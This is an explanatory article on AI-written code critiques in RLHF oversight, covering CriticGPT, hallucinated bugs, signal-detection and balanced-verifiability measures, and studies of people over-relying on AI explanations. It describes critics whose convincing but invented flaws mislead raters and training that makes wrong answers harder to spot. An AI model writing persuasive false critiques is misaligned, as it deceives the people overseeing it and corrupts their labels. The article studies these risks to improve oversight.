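# Bare flags and reasoned explanations in AI critiques shown to human judges

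## What an AI critique is and how it reaches a human judge

An AI critique is a statement by an AI system that a piece of work contains one or more flaws. The work may be a program, a summary, a factual claim or a mathematical proof, and in most of the research an AI system also produced the work. The system that writes the critique is the *critic*. The *judge* is the person who decides whether the work is good and, as part of that, whether the critique is right. A judge paid to label AI outputs is a *rater*.

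Critics differ in how they support a complaint. A *bare flag* marks something as wrong, or marks where the error is, without giving a reason. A *reasoned explanation* is a prose argument that the flagged item is a flaw. A *checkable justification* is support that the judge can check with less effort than judging the whole work, such as a quotation from the source, a counterexample or a failing test.

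### Why raters get AI critiques

Companies train chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and the developer trains the model towards outputs that would earn high ratings. If a rater misses a security hole in a tidy-looking program and rates it highly, training encourages more programs like it. In an early OpenAI study, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues warned that a model might in this way learn to give answers that look good but are systematically flawed.

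Human raters often have trouble judging AI output. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), 475 people with web access checked 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Individual ratings matched the reference labels 75.1% of the time, and the majority verdict on each sentence matched 80.6% of the time, compared with 87.7% for an AI rater with a search engine. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), paid contractors with a median of five years' Python experience spent around fifty minutes reviewing each of ChatGPT's code answers, but some still did not know the libraries that the code used. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which collected people's preferences between pairs of answers, found that even trained annotators repeatedly met pairs they could not confidently choose between. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's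 mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), the problem gets worse as models improve, because their remaining mistakes are subtler.

Leaving all the rating to AI would lose some accuracy, though. On the 280 sentences about which Jain and colleagues' AI rater was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3% of the time. Such gaps are why researchers are interested in *scalable oversight*, the search for methods that help people supervise AI work they could not judge well unaided. Showing raters a critique is one of the simplest such methods. It assumes, as Saunders and colleagues spell out, that checking a proposed flaw is easier than finding one. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) gives an early result in favour of the method. Labellers evaluated short summaries, some of which other people had written to mislead. They spotted the intended flaw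 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with eight critiques from a GPT-3-style model. That is a real gain on a task that takes a person about ten minutes, but labellers still missed more than half of the intended flaws.

### From a question to a training label

Saunders and colleagues give a nontechnical example. A model was asked to summarise the setting of a short story about a quiet king, and it described a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game. The story's last words, which thank "Minecraft Steve", support this, and the judge marked the critique as helpful. Judges also needed to be able to mark a critique as unhelpful, because the researchers made the critic produce one even when the answer was perfect, so the existence of a critique was not evidence of a flaw.

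In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) asked 47 people, most of them students, to write a Python function that takes a file path and returns the file, but never opens anything outside a folder called "/safedir". Four of the 33 people who had an assistant built on OpenAI's Codex wrote a secure version (12%), as did four of the 14 who had no assistant (29%). After controlling for experience and security training, the researchers found that the assistant made no detectable difference on this task. Most people in both groups did not write a secure version.

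McAleese and colleagues put the same question to GPT-4 and passed the answer to CriticGPT, a GPT-4-based model they had trained to criticise code. Such a critic receives the question and answer together and returns comments, each tied to a quoted part of the answer. The rater reads the answer with the comments beside it and decides whether each comment is right and how good the answer is. The rating of the answer becomes the training label. The developer uses many such labels to train a reward model, which learns to predict human ratings, and then adjusts the answering model until its outputs score well with the reward model. The label is usually a number or a preference between two answers, so it does not record which comment swayed the rater or whether that comment was true.

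Critiques can change the labels people give. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless", and where it reported a problem, they asked people to review the answer again with the critique. In 24% of those cases, the reviewers decided that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% had their ratings lowered as much. Part of that gap may come from selection, since the assisted reviewers saw only answers that CriticGPT had already flagged. The percentages also don't show that the lower ratings were correct. McAleese and colleagues assumed, but did not test, that raters who catch more bugs will produce a better model, because training one model with assisted ratings and another without would have cost too much.

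The same loop trains the critic. Contractors rated CriticGPT's critiques, a reward model learned to predict those ratings, and CriticGPT was trained to score highly on the reward model. A critique can therefore earn a high reward merely because contractors found it convincing, and McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that contractors may struggle to validate a critique that makes an obscure claim.

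### One flaw in three forms

GPT-4's answer to the "/safedir" question boils down to this:

```
full_path = the requested path, written out in full
if full_path does not start with "/safedir":
    refuse
open full_path
```

This check looks sensible, but it only compares characters. A path such as "/safedir_backup/notes.txt" also starts with "/safedir", so the program opens a file in a different folder. A critic could report this flaw in any of the following ways.

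- **Bare flag.** "The line that checks the path is wrong."
- **Reasoned explanation.** "The function decides whether a file is inside the folder by comparing the first characters of its path with the folder's name. Any neighbouring folder whose name begins the same way will therefore count as safe, and a user could read files that the function ought to refuse."
- **Checkable justification.** "Ask for /safedir_backup/notes.txt. The function should refuse. It opens the file."

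A bare flag shows the judge where to look but leaves them to work out what, if anything, is wrong. An explanation saves them that work, provided that they can follow it and it is true. A critique that gives an input and the wrong result it produces requires very little trust, since a judge who can run the function can try it, though a proper test needs a few more lines to create the folder and the file first.

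CriticGPT's actual comment was a reasoned explanation. It called the check insecure because users could exploit it "with symlinks or by naming directories similarly", and it recommended another function, commonpath, or a more robust method. Both dangers are real. A symlink is a file that points to another location, so one inside "/safedir" can lead out of it. But commonpath only compares the written paths folder by folder, which stops "/safedir_backup" but not symlinks. According to Python's *os.path* documentation, the function that follows symlinks to their true location is realpath. A rater who accepted the whole comment would therefore have been right about the flaw but a little too confident in the fix. CriticGPT also criticized the program for opening files only for reading, which the question did not rule out. McAleese and colleagues concede that it overstated the other issues in this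 code. A reported flaw that exists but is too minor to matter for the judgment is a *nitpick*.

The flaw is serious and occurs in real software. GitHub's *Partial path traversal vulnerability*, a help page for its code-scanning tool CodeQL, describes the same mistake in Java, rates its security severity at 9.3, and recommends adding a slash to the end of the folder's name before the comparison. GCVE's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025), a vulnerability record from July 2025, lists the flaw in a reference file server for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data.

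### A fluent explanation of a flaw that is not there

Suppose that the critic had written this about the same program:

"The function checks how the path begins but ignores the two-dot notation that moves up one folder. A user can ask for /safedir/../etc/passwd, which passes the check because it starts with the approved name, but leads out of the folder to the system's password file."

This is an *invented flaw*, a reported flaw that does not exist, also called a hallucinated bug in the literature. The program writes out the full path with Python's abspath function, which also collapses ".." references, according to the documentation. The path is therefore "/etc/passwd" when the program checks it. That does not start with "/safedir", so the program rejects it.

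This explanation is worded as specifically and calmly as the true one, and it even names an input. A judge with some background in security may find it more believable than the true one, because it would be correct about a lot of similar code. Perry and colleagues observed that their assistant often checked how the path began but typically skipped the step that tidies it up, and the two-dot trick works on code like that. The claim is false here only because a function call two lines above the line in question tidies up the path.

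A judge can't tell the real flaw from the false one by rereading the prose. Looking up abspath would show that the two-dot claim is false, if the judge thinks to do it. But consulting an authority may mislead the judge. In May 2026, another of GitHub's CodeQL help pages, *Uncontrolled data used in path expression*, marked as "GOOD" a Python example that normalizes the path and then checks whether it starts with "/server/static/images", with no closing slash. By the reasoning on GitHub's own Java page, that example would let a user into a neighbouring folder called "images_backup". A judge who relied on the Python page would rightly dismiss the two-dot claim but wrongly dismiss the real flaw too. Running both inputs takes a minute and settles both claims, because the function opens "/safedir_backup/notes.txt" and refuses the two-dot path. An input helps the judge only if the judge runs it,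 and otherwise just makes the critique more persuasive.

McAleese and colleagues print a set of CriticGPT's comments on an encryption program and note that at least one describes a hallucinated bug. They don't indicate which one, so that readers are in the same position as a rater. OpenAI admitted in 2024 that trainers sometimes mislabel answers after seeing invented problems.

### Two ways to be wrong

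A judge who receives a critique can accept it or reject it, and the flaw can be real or not.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flaw is real | Correct | Under-reliance |
| Flaw is invented | Over-reliance | Correct |

*Over-reliance* means accepting AI advice that is wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting AI advice that is right. A critic's *precision* is the share of its reported flaws that are real, and its *recall* is the share of real flaws that it reports. Precision can affect reliance, because a judge who has seen several invented flaws in a row has good reason to doubt the next one.

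Either error can lead to a wrong label, though it doesn't always show. A rater who believed the two-dot explanation would mark GPT-4's program down, which it deserves, but for a different reason. If the missing slash were added, the program would no longer have the folder-name flaw, but the same rater would still penalise it because of the two-dot explanation. A rater who dismissed a bare flag on the original program would reward a flawed program.

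A critic's reasons show the judge where to look, and a bad reason can reveal that the flag is wrong. But the critic has learned to write what people find convincing, and it writes with the same confidence whether or not the flaw exists. Jain and colleagues found that showing raters an AI's explanation along with its verdict and confidence led to over-reliance, while showing only search results and evidence did not. A higher acceptance rate for critiques with reasons is therefore not enough to show that the reasons help judges, who may be accepting more wrong flags as well as more correct ones.

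## Measuring whether a justification helps a judge

To find out whether reasons help, researchers have to count judges' responses to right and wrong flags separately. In a hypothetical example, a critic raises 100 flags, 60 right and 40 wrong. One group of judges sees the bare flags, and a comparable group sees the same flags with reasoned explanations.

| | Bare: accepted | Bare: rejected | Explained: accepted | Explained: rejected |
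| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flag is right (60) | 45 | 15 | 54 | 6 |
| Flag is wrong (40) | 20 | 20 | 28 | 12 |

Judges accept 65 bare flags and 82 explained ones, but their accuracy hardly changes. They judge 65 bare flags correctly (45 rightly accepted, 20 rightly rejected) and 66 explained flags correctly (54 rightly accepted, 12 rightly rejected). The explanations led judges to accept nine more correct flags but also eight more incorrect ones, so measuring only acceptance would make the explanations look like a success.

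### Telling flags apart and leaning towards yes

Signal detection theory measures how well judges distinguish right flags from wrong ones separately from how inclined they are to accept flags in general. Acceptance mixes the two. Psychologists use the theory wherever people must tell two kinds of thing apart, and *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the formulas.

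The theory assumes that every flag leaves the judge with some impression of how convincing it is. Right flags are more convincing on average, but the two sets of impressions overlap, like two bell curves of equal width whose centres lie some distance apart. The judge accepts any flag that is more convincing than a personal cut-off. Let H be the share of right flags that judges accept, and F the share of wrong flags that they accept. Then:

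- sensitivity: d' = z(H) − z(F)
- response bias: c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. Sensitivity is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. It is zero for a judge who can't tell right flags from wrong ones. Response bias, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the curves. It is negative if the judge leans towards accepting flags and positive if the judge leans towards rejecting them.

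In the invented example, H is 0.75 and F is 0.50 for bare flags, which gives a d' of 0.67 and a c of −0.34. For explained flags, H is 0.90 and F is 0.70, so d' is 0.76 and c is −0.90. The explanations have mostly lowered the cut-off. If each flag gets one independent verdict, the standard error of the change in d' is about 0.4, far larger than the change of 0.08. The shift in c is nearly three times its own standard error. (The formulas break down if judges accept all or none of the flags of one kind, because z is then infinite. A common repair adds half a flag to every cell of the table.)

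Accuracy is a poor substitute for d' because it depends on the critic's precision. Suppose that H and F stay the same but 90 of the 100 flags are right. Explanations then raise accuracy from 72.5% to 84%. If only 20 flags are right, they lower it from 55% to 42%. Explanations make no difference to accuracy at a precision of about 57%, which is why the example with 60 right flags shows almost no change.

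So a lower cut-off is sometimes useful. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which applies signal detection to people's acceptance of AI advice, concludes that leaning towards acceptance improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person and can hurt when the person is more accurate. But raters could develop this lean without an explanation, just by hearing that the critic is usually right, and it doesn't make them better at catching an invented flaw. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) argues that "appropriate reliance", the field's usual target, lacks a formal statistical basis and can lead to contradictions. It proposes separating how often people follow a recommendation from how well they tell one situation from another.

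*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) found a real counterpart to the invented pattern. The study gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. Some people worked alone. Others saw a recommendation that GPT-4 had produced in advance, which was right 70% of the time. A further group also saw an explanation and cues about the recommendation's uncertainty. Neither overall accuracy nor d' differed significantly between the groups, but the cut-off, c, did. Compared with working alone, c was 0.19 lower with a recommendation and 0.34 lower when the explanation and cues were added. Participants who knew more about the task had a higher d' but no different c, so knowledge did not protect them from the shift.

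Two details limit how far this result carries over to critiques. H and F in this experiment describe verdicts about themes, so the lower c means participants were more willing to declare a theme present, which is not quite the same as being more willing to accept advice. The explanations also came with uncertainty cues, so Benk and Miller can't attribute the extra shift to the explanations alone.

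*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows how a summary score can mislead. Natural-language explanations raised appropriate reliance, which means following right advice and overriding wrong advice, by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 points in another. But the effect of explanations on how often people followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. In one comparison, people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them. The paper warns against reading the gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

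### Balanced verifiability

Comparing H and F between two groups shows how many verdicts changed but not which ones. Explanations might lead judges to accept correct flags they would otherwise have dismissed, accept wrong flags they would otherwise have rejected, or both. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) propose a measure that tracks which verdicts change. In their study, a language model answers questions and justifies its answers in writing, and a rater decides whether each answer is correct. The measure also applies to critiques if the flag takes the place of the answer.

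Raters judge each answer from the answer alone and also with the justification in view. The first verdict sorts the answers into four cells:

| | Rater right without the justification | Rater wrong without the justification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer is right | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN) |
| Answer is wrong | True negative (TN) | False positive (FP) |

Within each cell, the score v is the share of answers that raters judge correctly once they have the justification. In the TP and TN cells the justification only has to avoid doing damage. In the FN and FP cells it has to correct a mistake. Balanced verifiability is the plain average of the four:

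v_bal = (v_TP + v_FN + v_TN + v_FP) / 4

Equal weights stop a rater from scoring well by agreeing with a model that is usually right. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly, a rater who accepts every answer is 90% accurate. That rater's v_bal is only 0.5, because they score 1 in the two right-answer cells and 0 in the others. A rater who rejects every answer also gets 0.5. Weighting easy and hard cases equally also keeps a justification from earning most of its score on answers the rater could judge without it.

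The invented flags illustrate what this adds. Suppose that, with explanations, judges accept 43 of the 45 right flags they had accepted bare and 11 of the 15 they had dismissed. They still reject ten of the 20 wrong flags they had rejected bare, and they now reject two of the 20 they had accepted. These numbers match the totals in the first table. The four scores are 0.96, 0.73, 0.50 and 0.10, and v_bal is 0.57. The explanations helped judges recover most of the right flags they had dismissed but rarely helped them catch the wrong flags they had accepted, and they reversed half of the judges' correct rejections.

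#### The human study

Zhu and colleagues mostly used AI raters (GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite), so they first checked these raters against people. They took 40 competition-level maths questions with a model's responses, ten from each cell, and recruited 19 undergraduates who had passed a screening test. Each student judged eight answers without justifications and eight with them, and never saw the same question twice. They had up to four minutes per answer, could not use scratch paper or calculators, and earned more for greater accuracy.

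The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the justification. With fewer than 150 judgments in each condition, the gap is about four verdicts, so it is not evidence that justifications do harm. It does suggest that the justifications told these students little beyond what they could work out alone. Both figures also pool right and wrong answers, so the justifications could have made the students more or less willing to accept answers without changing their overall accuracy much.

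Justifications helped weaker judges a lot. When the AI raters had to judge without reasoning first, their accuracy was 55.0% when they saw only the answer and 84.8% when they also saw the justification. When they could reason first, they reached 85.0% without a justification. A justification can evidently replace work the judge has not done, so the results of such studies depend heavily on who the judges are and how much time they get.

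To stand in for people, Zhu and colleagues chose AI raters that reason before judging bare answers but judge immediately when they see a justification. Cohen's kappa between these raters and the students was 0.48 for bare answers and 0.50 for answers with justifications, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This is moderate by the usual conventions, though Zhu and colleagues call it high, and all their later results depend on it.

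#### More accurate models

Zhu and colleagues then compared seven models on five sets of 200 questions, two in maths and three in factual knowledge. The more accurate models tended to have lower balanced verifiability. On grade-school maths, DeepSeek-V3 answered 95.9% of questions correctly and had a v_bal of 0.57. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B answered 77.9% correctly and had a v_bal of 0.80. Nearly all of the difference in v_bal came from wrong answers. When raters had wrongly accepted an answer on sight, Llama's justification led them to catch the error 60% of the time, while DeepSeek's did so 7% of the time.

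The pattern has exceptions. Llama 4 Maverick answered 90.3% of the competition-level questions correctly and had the highest v_bal of the seven models on them, 0.83. On MMLU-Pro, a hard test of academic knowledge, DeepSeek-V3 was about twice as accurate as Llama 3.1 8B and had almost the same v_bal.

v_bal is also hard to interpret for very accurate models. DeepSeek-V3 got 98.5% of the 200 competition questions right, which leaves only three wrong answers to fill two of the four cells, so half of its v_bal on that test depends on those three answers. The questions that a strong model gets wrong are also probably the hardest ones, where any error would be difficult to spot. Zhu and colleagues suggest testing identical justifications across models to separate the quality of a justification from the capability of the model. Until someone does that, it is safer to conclude that accuracy does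 not ensure verifiability than that accuracy reduces it.

The results on training bear more directly on RLHF, because one of the training stages also teaches the model from preferences between answers. Zhu and colleagues followed two open models, Tulu 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, from raw pre-trained model to finished assistant. Between the first stage and the last, v_bal rose by 0.05 to 0.13 for both models on all four tests in their tables, although they describe verifiability as stagnant across the stages. The gain came mainly from raters accepting right answers that they had at first rejected. For wrong answers that raters had correctly rejected at first, the score fell for both models on all four tests, so raters more often abandoned a correct rejection after reading the finished models' justifications. On grade-school maths, the share of initially missed errors that raters went on to catch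 fell from 72% to 60% when Tulu was trained on preferences between answers. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this training polishes all answers, including wrong ones, and removes cues that would have revealed the errors.

#### Rewriting the justification

Zhu and colleagues tested whether better writing could fix this by keeping each answer the same and having a model rewrite only the justification. Making it more formal, breaking it into numbered steps or simplifying the language lowered v_bal on grade-school maths for all three models they tried, and had small, mixed effects on the competition questions. Rewriting only the least confident justifications to sound uncertain did little better than making all of them sound uncertain, because a model that doesn't know when it is wrong can't hedge in the right places. The gains were typically below 0.02.

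Two methods worked. *Reflect-and-rephrase* gives a model several alternative responses to the same question. The model notes where they disagree with the original, then rewrites the justification to show the doubtful steps. This raised v_bal by 0.02 to 0.08 on both maths tests for all three models, but gave no consistent gain on factual questions. *Oracle-rephrase* raised v_bal on factual questions by 0.03 to 0.09. It extracts the individual claims from a justification, has a stronger model (Claude Sonnet 4.5) mark each one as correct, incorrect or not verifiable, and inserts a note beside any claim that failed.

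Both methods plausibly beat the changes of style because they add information that the original justification lacked. But the notes in oracle-rephrase are AI verdicts, so a rater who reads "this claim is incorrect" may just defer to the stronger model and repeat its mistakes. Only AI raters judged the rewritten justifications, so it is unclear whether people would gain as much.

### Whether the judge changed their mind

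A judge who accepts a correct flag may have already spotted the flaw, in which case the flag deserves no credit. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) states that when a person's first decision agrees with the AI's advice, researchers cannot infer that the person relied on it, because they may have followed their own judgment. To measure the effect of advice, researchers need to know what the judge thought before seeing it.

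Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask for a decision, show the advice, and then ask again. They count only the cases where the first decision and the advice conflict, and compute two ratios:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR): of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
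- Relative self-reliance (RSR): of the cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person held firm.

For critiques, the judge reviews the work alone first. Among the lines where the judge saw nothing wrong but the critic then raises a flag, RAIR is the share of correct flags the judge accepts, and RSR is the share of wrong flags the judge rejects. The ideal is 1 on both. A judge who accepts every flag scores 1 on RAIR and 0 on RSR.

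Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 200 people, who decided whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake with advice from a simple text classifier. For half of them, the interface also highlighted the words that had driven the classifier's verdict. RAIR was 29.6% without highlights and 38.9% with them, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. RSR was 71.9% without highlights and 69.5% with them, which was not a significant difference. Schemmer and colleagues infer that the highlights did not simply make people rely on the AI more often, since that would have lowered RSR significantly as well. This inference is shaky because the uncertainty around the RSR figure allows for a drop as large as the gain in RAIR. The task was also very hard for the participants, who were right about 55% of the time on their own, when guessing would have given 50%.

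*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports a clearer trade-off. Explanations that included examples gave a higher RAIR than explanations that listed important features, but a lower RSR than no explanation at all, so either ratio alone would have been misleading. Researchers have not settled on these ratios, though. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, describes three main approaches and finds limited research on whether they are valid across different kinds of task.

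### What a study has to include

All of these measures need a record of which flags are right, and that record can't come from the judges being tested. When McAleese and colleagues had "flawless" answers reviewed again, the reviewers themselves decided whether CriticGPT had found a serious problem, so their verdicts can't be used to compute H or F.

A study also needs wrong flags, because without them F can't be calculated and anything that makes judges more agreeable looks like an improvement. And it needs a group that sees the same flags without reasons. OpenAI's early summary experiment had neither. It compared labellers who saw critiques with labellers who had no help, and counted only the intended flaws they found. The gain might have come from the reasons in the critiques or just from being told where to look.

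A good critic may not produce enough wrong flags to study, so researchers have to seek them out or write them. Schemmer and colleagues' classifier was 86% accurate, but they chose the reviews so that exactly half of its advice was wrong. This gives a firm estimate of both ratios, but no user would normally meet that mix. In principle, researchers can use arithmetic to apply H and F to a more realistic mix, as in the 90-flag and 20-flag versions of the invented example. That works only if judges keep the same cut-off, and Benk and Miller found that people who saw recommendations, with or without explanations, lowered theirs between the training round and the test. A judge whose critic is wrong half the time may well end up with a different cut-off from one whose critic is wrong one time in ten.

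## Experiments on whether explanations raise acceptance of wrong advice

In most experiments that measure responses to right and wrong advice separately, an AI gives a verdict on a review, an exam question or the price of a car, with or without reasons, and a person makes the final decision. These experiments don't use critiques, but a critique is advice whose verdict is that something is wrong, so they are the nearest evidence on how reasons affect a judge who doesn't know whether the AI is right.

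### Why a stronger AI hides persuasion

Several studies in the late 2010s reported that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, reviewed eight of them and found that in every one the AI alone did better than people with its help. In a study of fake hotel reviews, for example, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI alone 87.0%, and people with the AI's help 74.6%.

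Such a result can't show whether the explanations helped people think or only made them give in. Let h be a person's accuracy alone and q the AI's accuracy. The cases where only the AI is right outnumber the cases where only the person is right by q − h, as a share of all cases. Someone who gives way to the AI in a random share s of their disagreements therefore ends up with an accuracy of

h + s(q − h)

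In the hotel-review study, q − h is 35.9 points, so a person who gave way in a random 65% of disagreements would reach 74.6% accuracy. An explanation that only made people more compliant would therefore raise both s and accuracy. When q and h are equal, the last term is zero, and accuracy can improve only if people give way in the right disagreements.

### An AI no better than its users

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose test items on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. In two of the three tasks, people decided whether a beer review or an Amazon book review was mostly positive or mostly negative. The third consisted of logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The advice came from RoBERTa, a language model that predates chatbots, which the researchers had trained further on each task.

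| Task | Items | People alone (pilot) | AI | Wrong recommendations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beer reviews | 50 | 87% | 84% | 8 |
| Book reviews | 50 | 85% | 84% | 8 |
| LSAT questions | 20 | 67% | 65% | 7 |

They recruited 1,626 people online and, after screening, had about 100 in each condition. One group worked alone, and another saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence as a percentage. The remaining groups saw both of these plus explanations in one of three forms: a case for the recommended answer only, a case for each of the AI's top two answers, or an "adaptive" version that added the second case only when the AI's confidence was low.

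For the reviews, explanations highlighted the phrases that supported an answer. Either LIME, a common method for estimating which words drove a model's verdict, or one of the researchers picked the phrases. For the LSAT questions, no automatic method produced reasonable explanations, so the researchers used written arguments of up to two sentences. They took those for correct answers from a test-preparation book and wrote those for incorrect answers in the same tone and length. When the AI recommended a wrong answer, participants therefore read a competent human argument for it, which makes the LSAT task the closest of the three to a reasoned explanation of an invented flaw.

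Participants had reason to be careful. They learned after each item whether they had been right, and on the reviews they earned a bonus only if their accuracy was above 90%, which nobody could reach by copying an AI that was right 84% of the time.

Advice improved accuracy on all three tasks. On beer reviews, people who saw the recommendation and its confidence were right 89% of the time, compared with 82% for people working alone in the main study. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any task, and people who also saw highlights for the recommended answer were right on 88% of the beer reviews.

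The average stayed flat because explanations had opposite effects depending on whether the AI was right. When it was right, people were more accurate if they saw its explanation than if they saw only its confidence. When it was wrong, explanations made them less accurate on the beer reviews and the LSAT questions. A beer review has only two possible labels, so lower accuracy on the wrong recommendations means that people accepted more of them. The AI labeled 42 of the beer reviews correctly and eight incorrectly, so for the two effects to cancel, accuracy on the wrong recommendations must have fallen about five points for each point it rose on the right ones.

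That split is weaker evidence than the overall result. Bansal and colleagues present it as a plot, without significance tests, and it depends on at most eight wrong recommendations per task. The pattern also reversed on the book reviews, where explaining the recommended answer improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that this happened because most people could spot the AI's mistakes about books unaided. After seeing these mistakes, people may have discounted its later advice. Among participants whose comments the researchers analysed for this task, 30% said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% for the LSAT.

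The other arrangements did not solve the problem. In a pilot with beer reviews, explaining the case for both answers led to less over-reliance than explaining the case for one, presumably because it reminded people that there was evidence on the other side. But it also helped less when the AI was right. The adaptive version made people agree less with the AI when its confidence was low, but this left them to find the answer alone, and accuracy did not rise significantly.

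### Later experiments with language models

Chatbots have since made it cheap to attach fluent prose to any verdict, and researchers have repeated the comparison with several generations of them.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict either whether a student had passed a course or whether a person in a 1994 census earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. Three groups also read its explanation, which the researchers had prompted it to make neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, but they did differ in how often people followed the prediction (p = 0.03). Marusich and colleagues report that explanations led people to follow both correct and incorrect predictions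 more often.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, studied a task closer to a rater's work. Their 95 participants (47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online) judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. GPT-4 supplied a label, and some versions of the interface added written reasoning, highlighting or both. Each person judged 20 replies in every version, and GPT-4's label was wrong for four of the 20. In three of those four cases, GPT-4 faulted a good reply, which is a kind of invented flaw.

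The next table gives the share of the wrongly labelled replies on which participants made the same mistake as GPT-4.

| What participants saw | Tutors | Online participants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI label | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| Label only | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Label and highlighting | 65.4% | 79.2% |
| Label and written reasoning | 75.0% | 79.7% |
| Label, highlighting and reasoning | 71.8% | 83.9% |

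Written reasoning significantly increased over-reliance, but highlighting did not. Reasoning also reduced under-reliance, and neither kind of explanation changed accuracy significantly. Most of the increase in errors came from the bare label, which raised the error rate by 14 points for tutors and 22 for the online participants. Adding written reasoning raised it by a further nine and four points. People misjudged about half of these replies without any AI involved (first row of the table), so the AI's errors fell on cases that people also found hard.

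The pattern was milder with a newer model, GPT-5.1. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people who had bought or valued used cars decided whether the asking prices in 16 real listings were reasonable or too high. Three independent automotive experts had set the correct answers. GPT-5.1's advice was right for three quarters of the listings in the pool, and half of the participants also read its explanation. Explanations significantly increased how often people followed right advice, from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice slightly less often with explanations, 37.7% of the time rather than 40.0%, but this difference was not significant, so accuracy improved.

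These explanations may have changed how often participants accepted wrong advice. Converted into percentages, the confidence interval for the change in how often they overrode it runs from a fall of about eight points to a rise of about four, so it includes a loss larger than the gain on right advice. Only 16 of the 64 listings in the pool carried wrong advice, and the average participant saw four of them.

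Accuracy rose because participants agreed more with an AI that was right more often than the average participant, as in the studies Bansal and colleagues criticised. Participants overrode the AI's advice in 30.5% of all trials, and about two thirds of those overrides replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

### Reasons for rejecting an idea

The experiments above ask people to choose between labels. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues studied something more like a critique, an AI's case for rejecting a piece of human work. In spring 2024 they recruited 228 people to screen 48 real entries to a health competition run by MIT Solve, which funds social ventures. Seventy-two of the screeners were staff, judges or others connected to MIT Solve, and the rest were students or recent graduates. Each person screened entries in two of three conditions: no AI, GPT-4's recommendation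 to pass or fail the entry, or that recommendation plus a rationale of around 200 words. A timer counted down two and a half minutes for each entry.

GPT-4 could recommend failing an entry on objective grounds, such as that no prototype existed, or on subjective grounds, chiefly that the entry was not good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time. The rationale made a difference only when the grounds were subjective. Screeners without AI passed these entries 76.3% of the time, compared with 56.0% for screeners who saw only the recommendation and 44.5% for those who also read the rationale. When the grounds were objective, the recommendation cut the pass rate by about 20 points, and the rationale made no significant difference. The rationale also had no added effect when GPT-4 recommended passing an entry. Experts and non-experts responded to the failing recommendations in much the same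 way.

These figures measure agreement, not error, because nobody had a correct answer for each entry. Lane and colleagues set GPT-4 to be strict, using a cut-off they describe as somewhat arbitrary, and it passed only 20 of the 48 entries. An extra rejection might therefore have been a good decision or a bad one. Outside judges' ratings provide some evidence that screeners who saw bare recommendations picked better entries than either those with no AI or those who read rationales. This was a supplementary analysis, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but the rationales changed decisions substantially without any sign that they improved them.

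Later accounts of the experiment place more emphasis on the risks of rationales. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) write in the conference paper *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* that rationales may increase the rejection of promising but unconventional ideas. iStart's trade-press article on the research, *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that evaluators given a rationale became less likely to challenge the AI when it was wrong.

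### Does any reason at all do the trick?

People may defer to a claim because it comes with a reason, whatever the reason is. The purest test of this uses placebic explanations, which contain nothing useful. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested them in intelligent systems, and according to *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, their work shows that placebic explanations can increase trust. Bansal and colleagues cite older psychological research in which people came to agree with an explanation even when it was wrong.

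An explanation can increase trust without making people more likely to accept the advice. Marusich and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Martens and colleagues in which readers found a written story about a model's prediction more convincing than the raw technical explanation in about nine cases out of ten. The stories did not change whether the readers' own decisions agreed with the model's.

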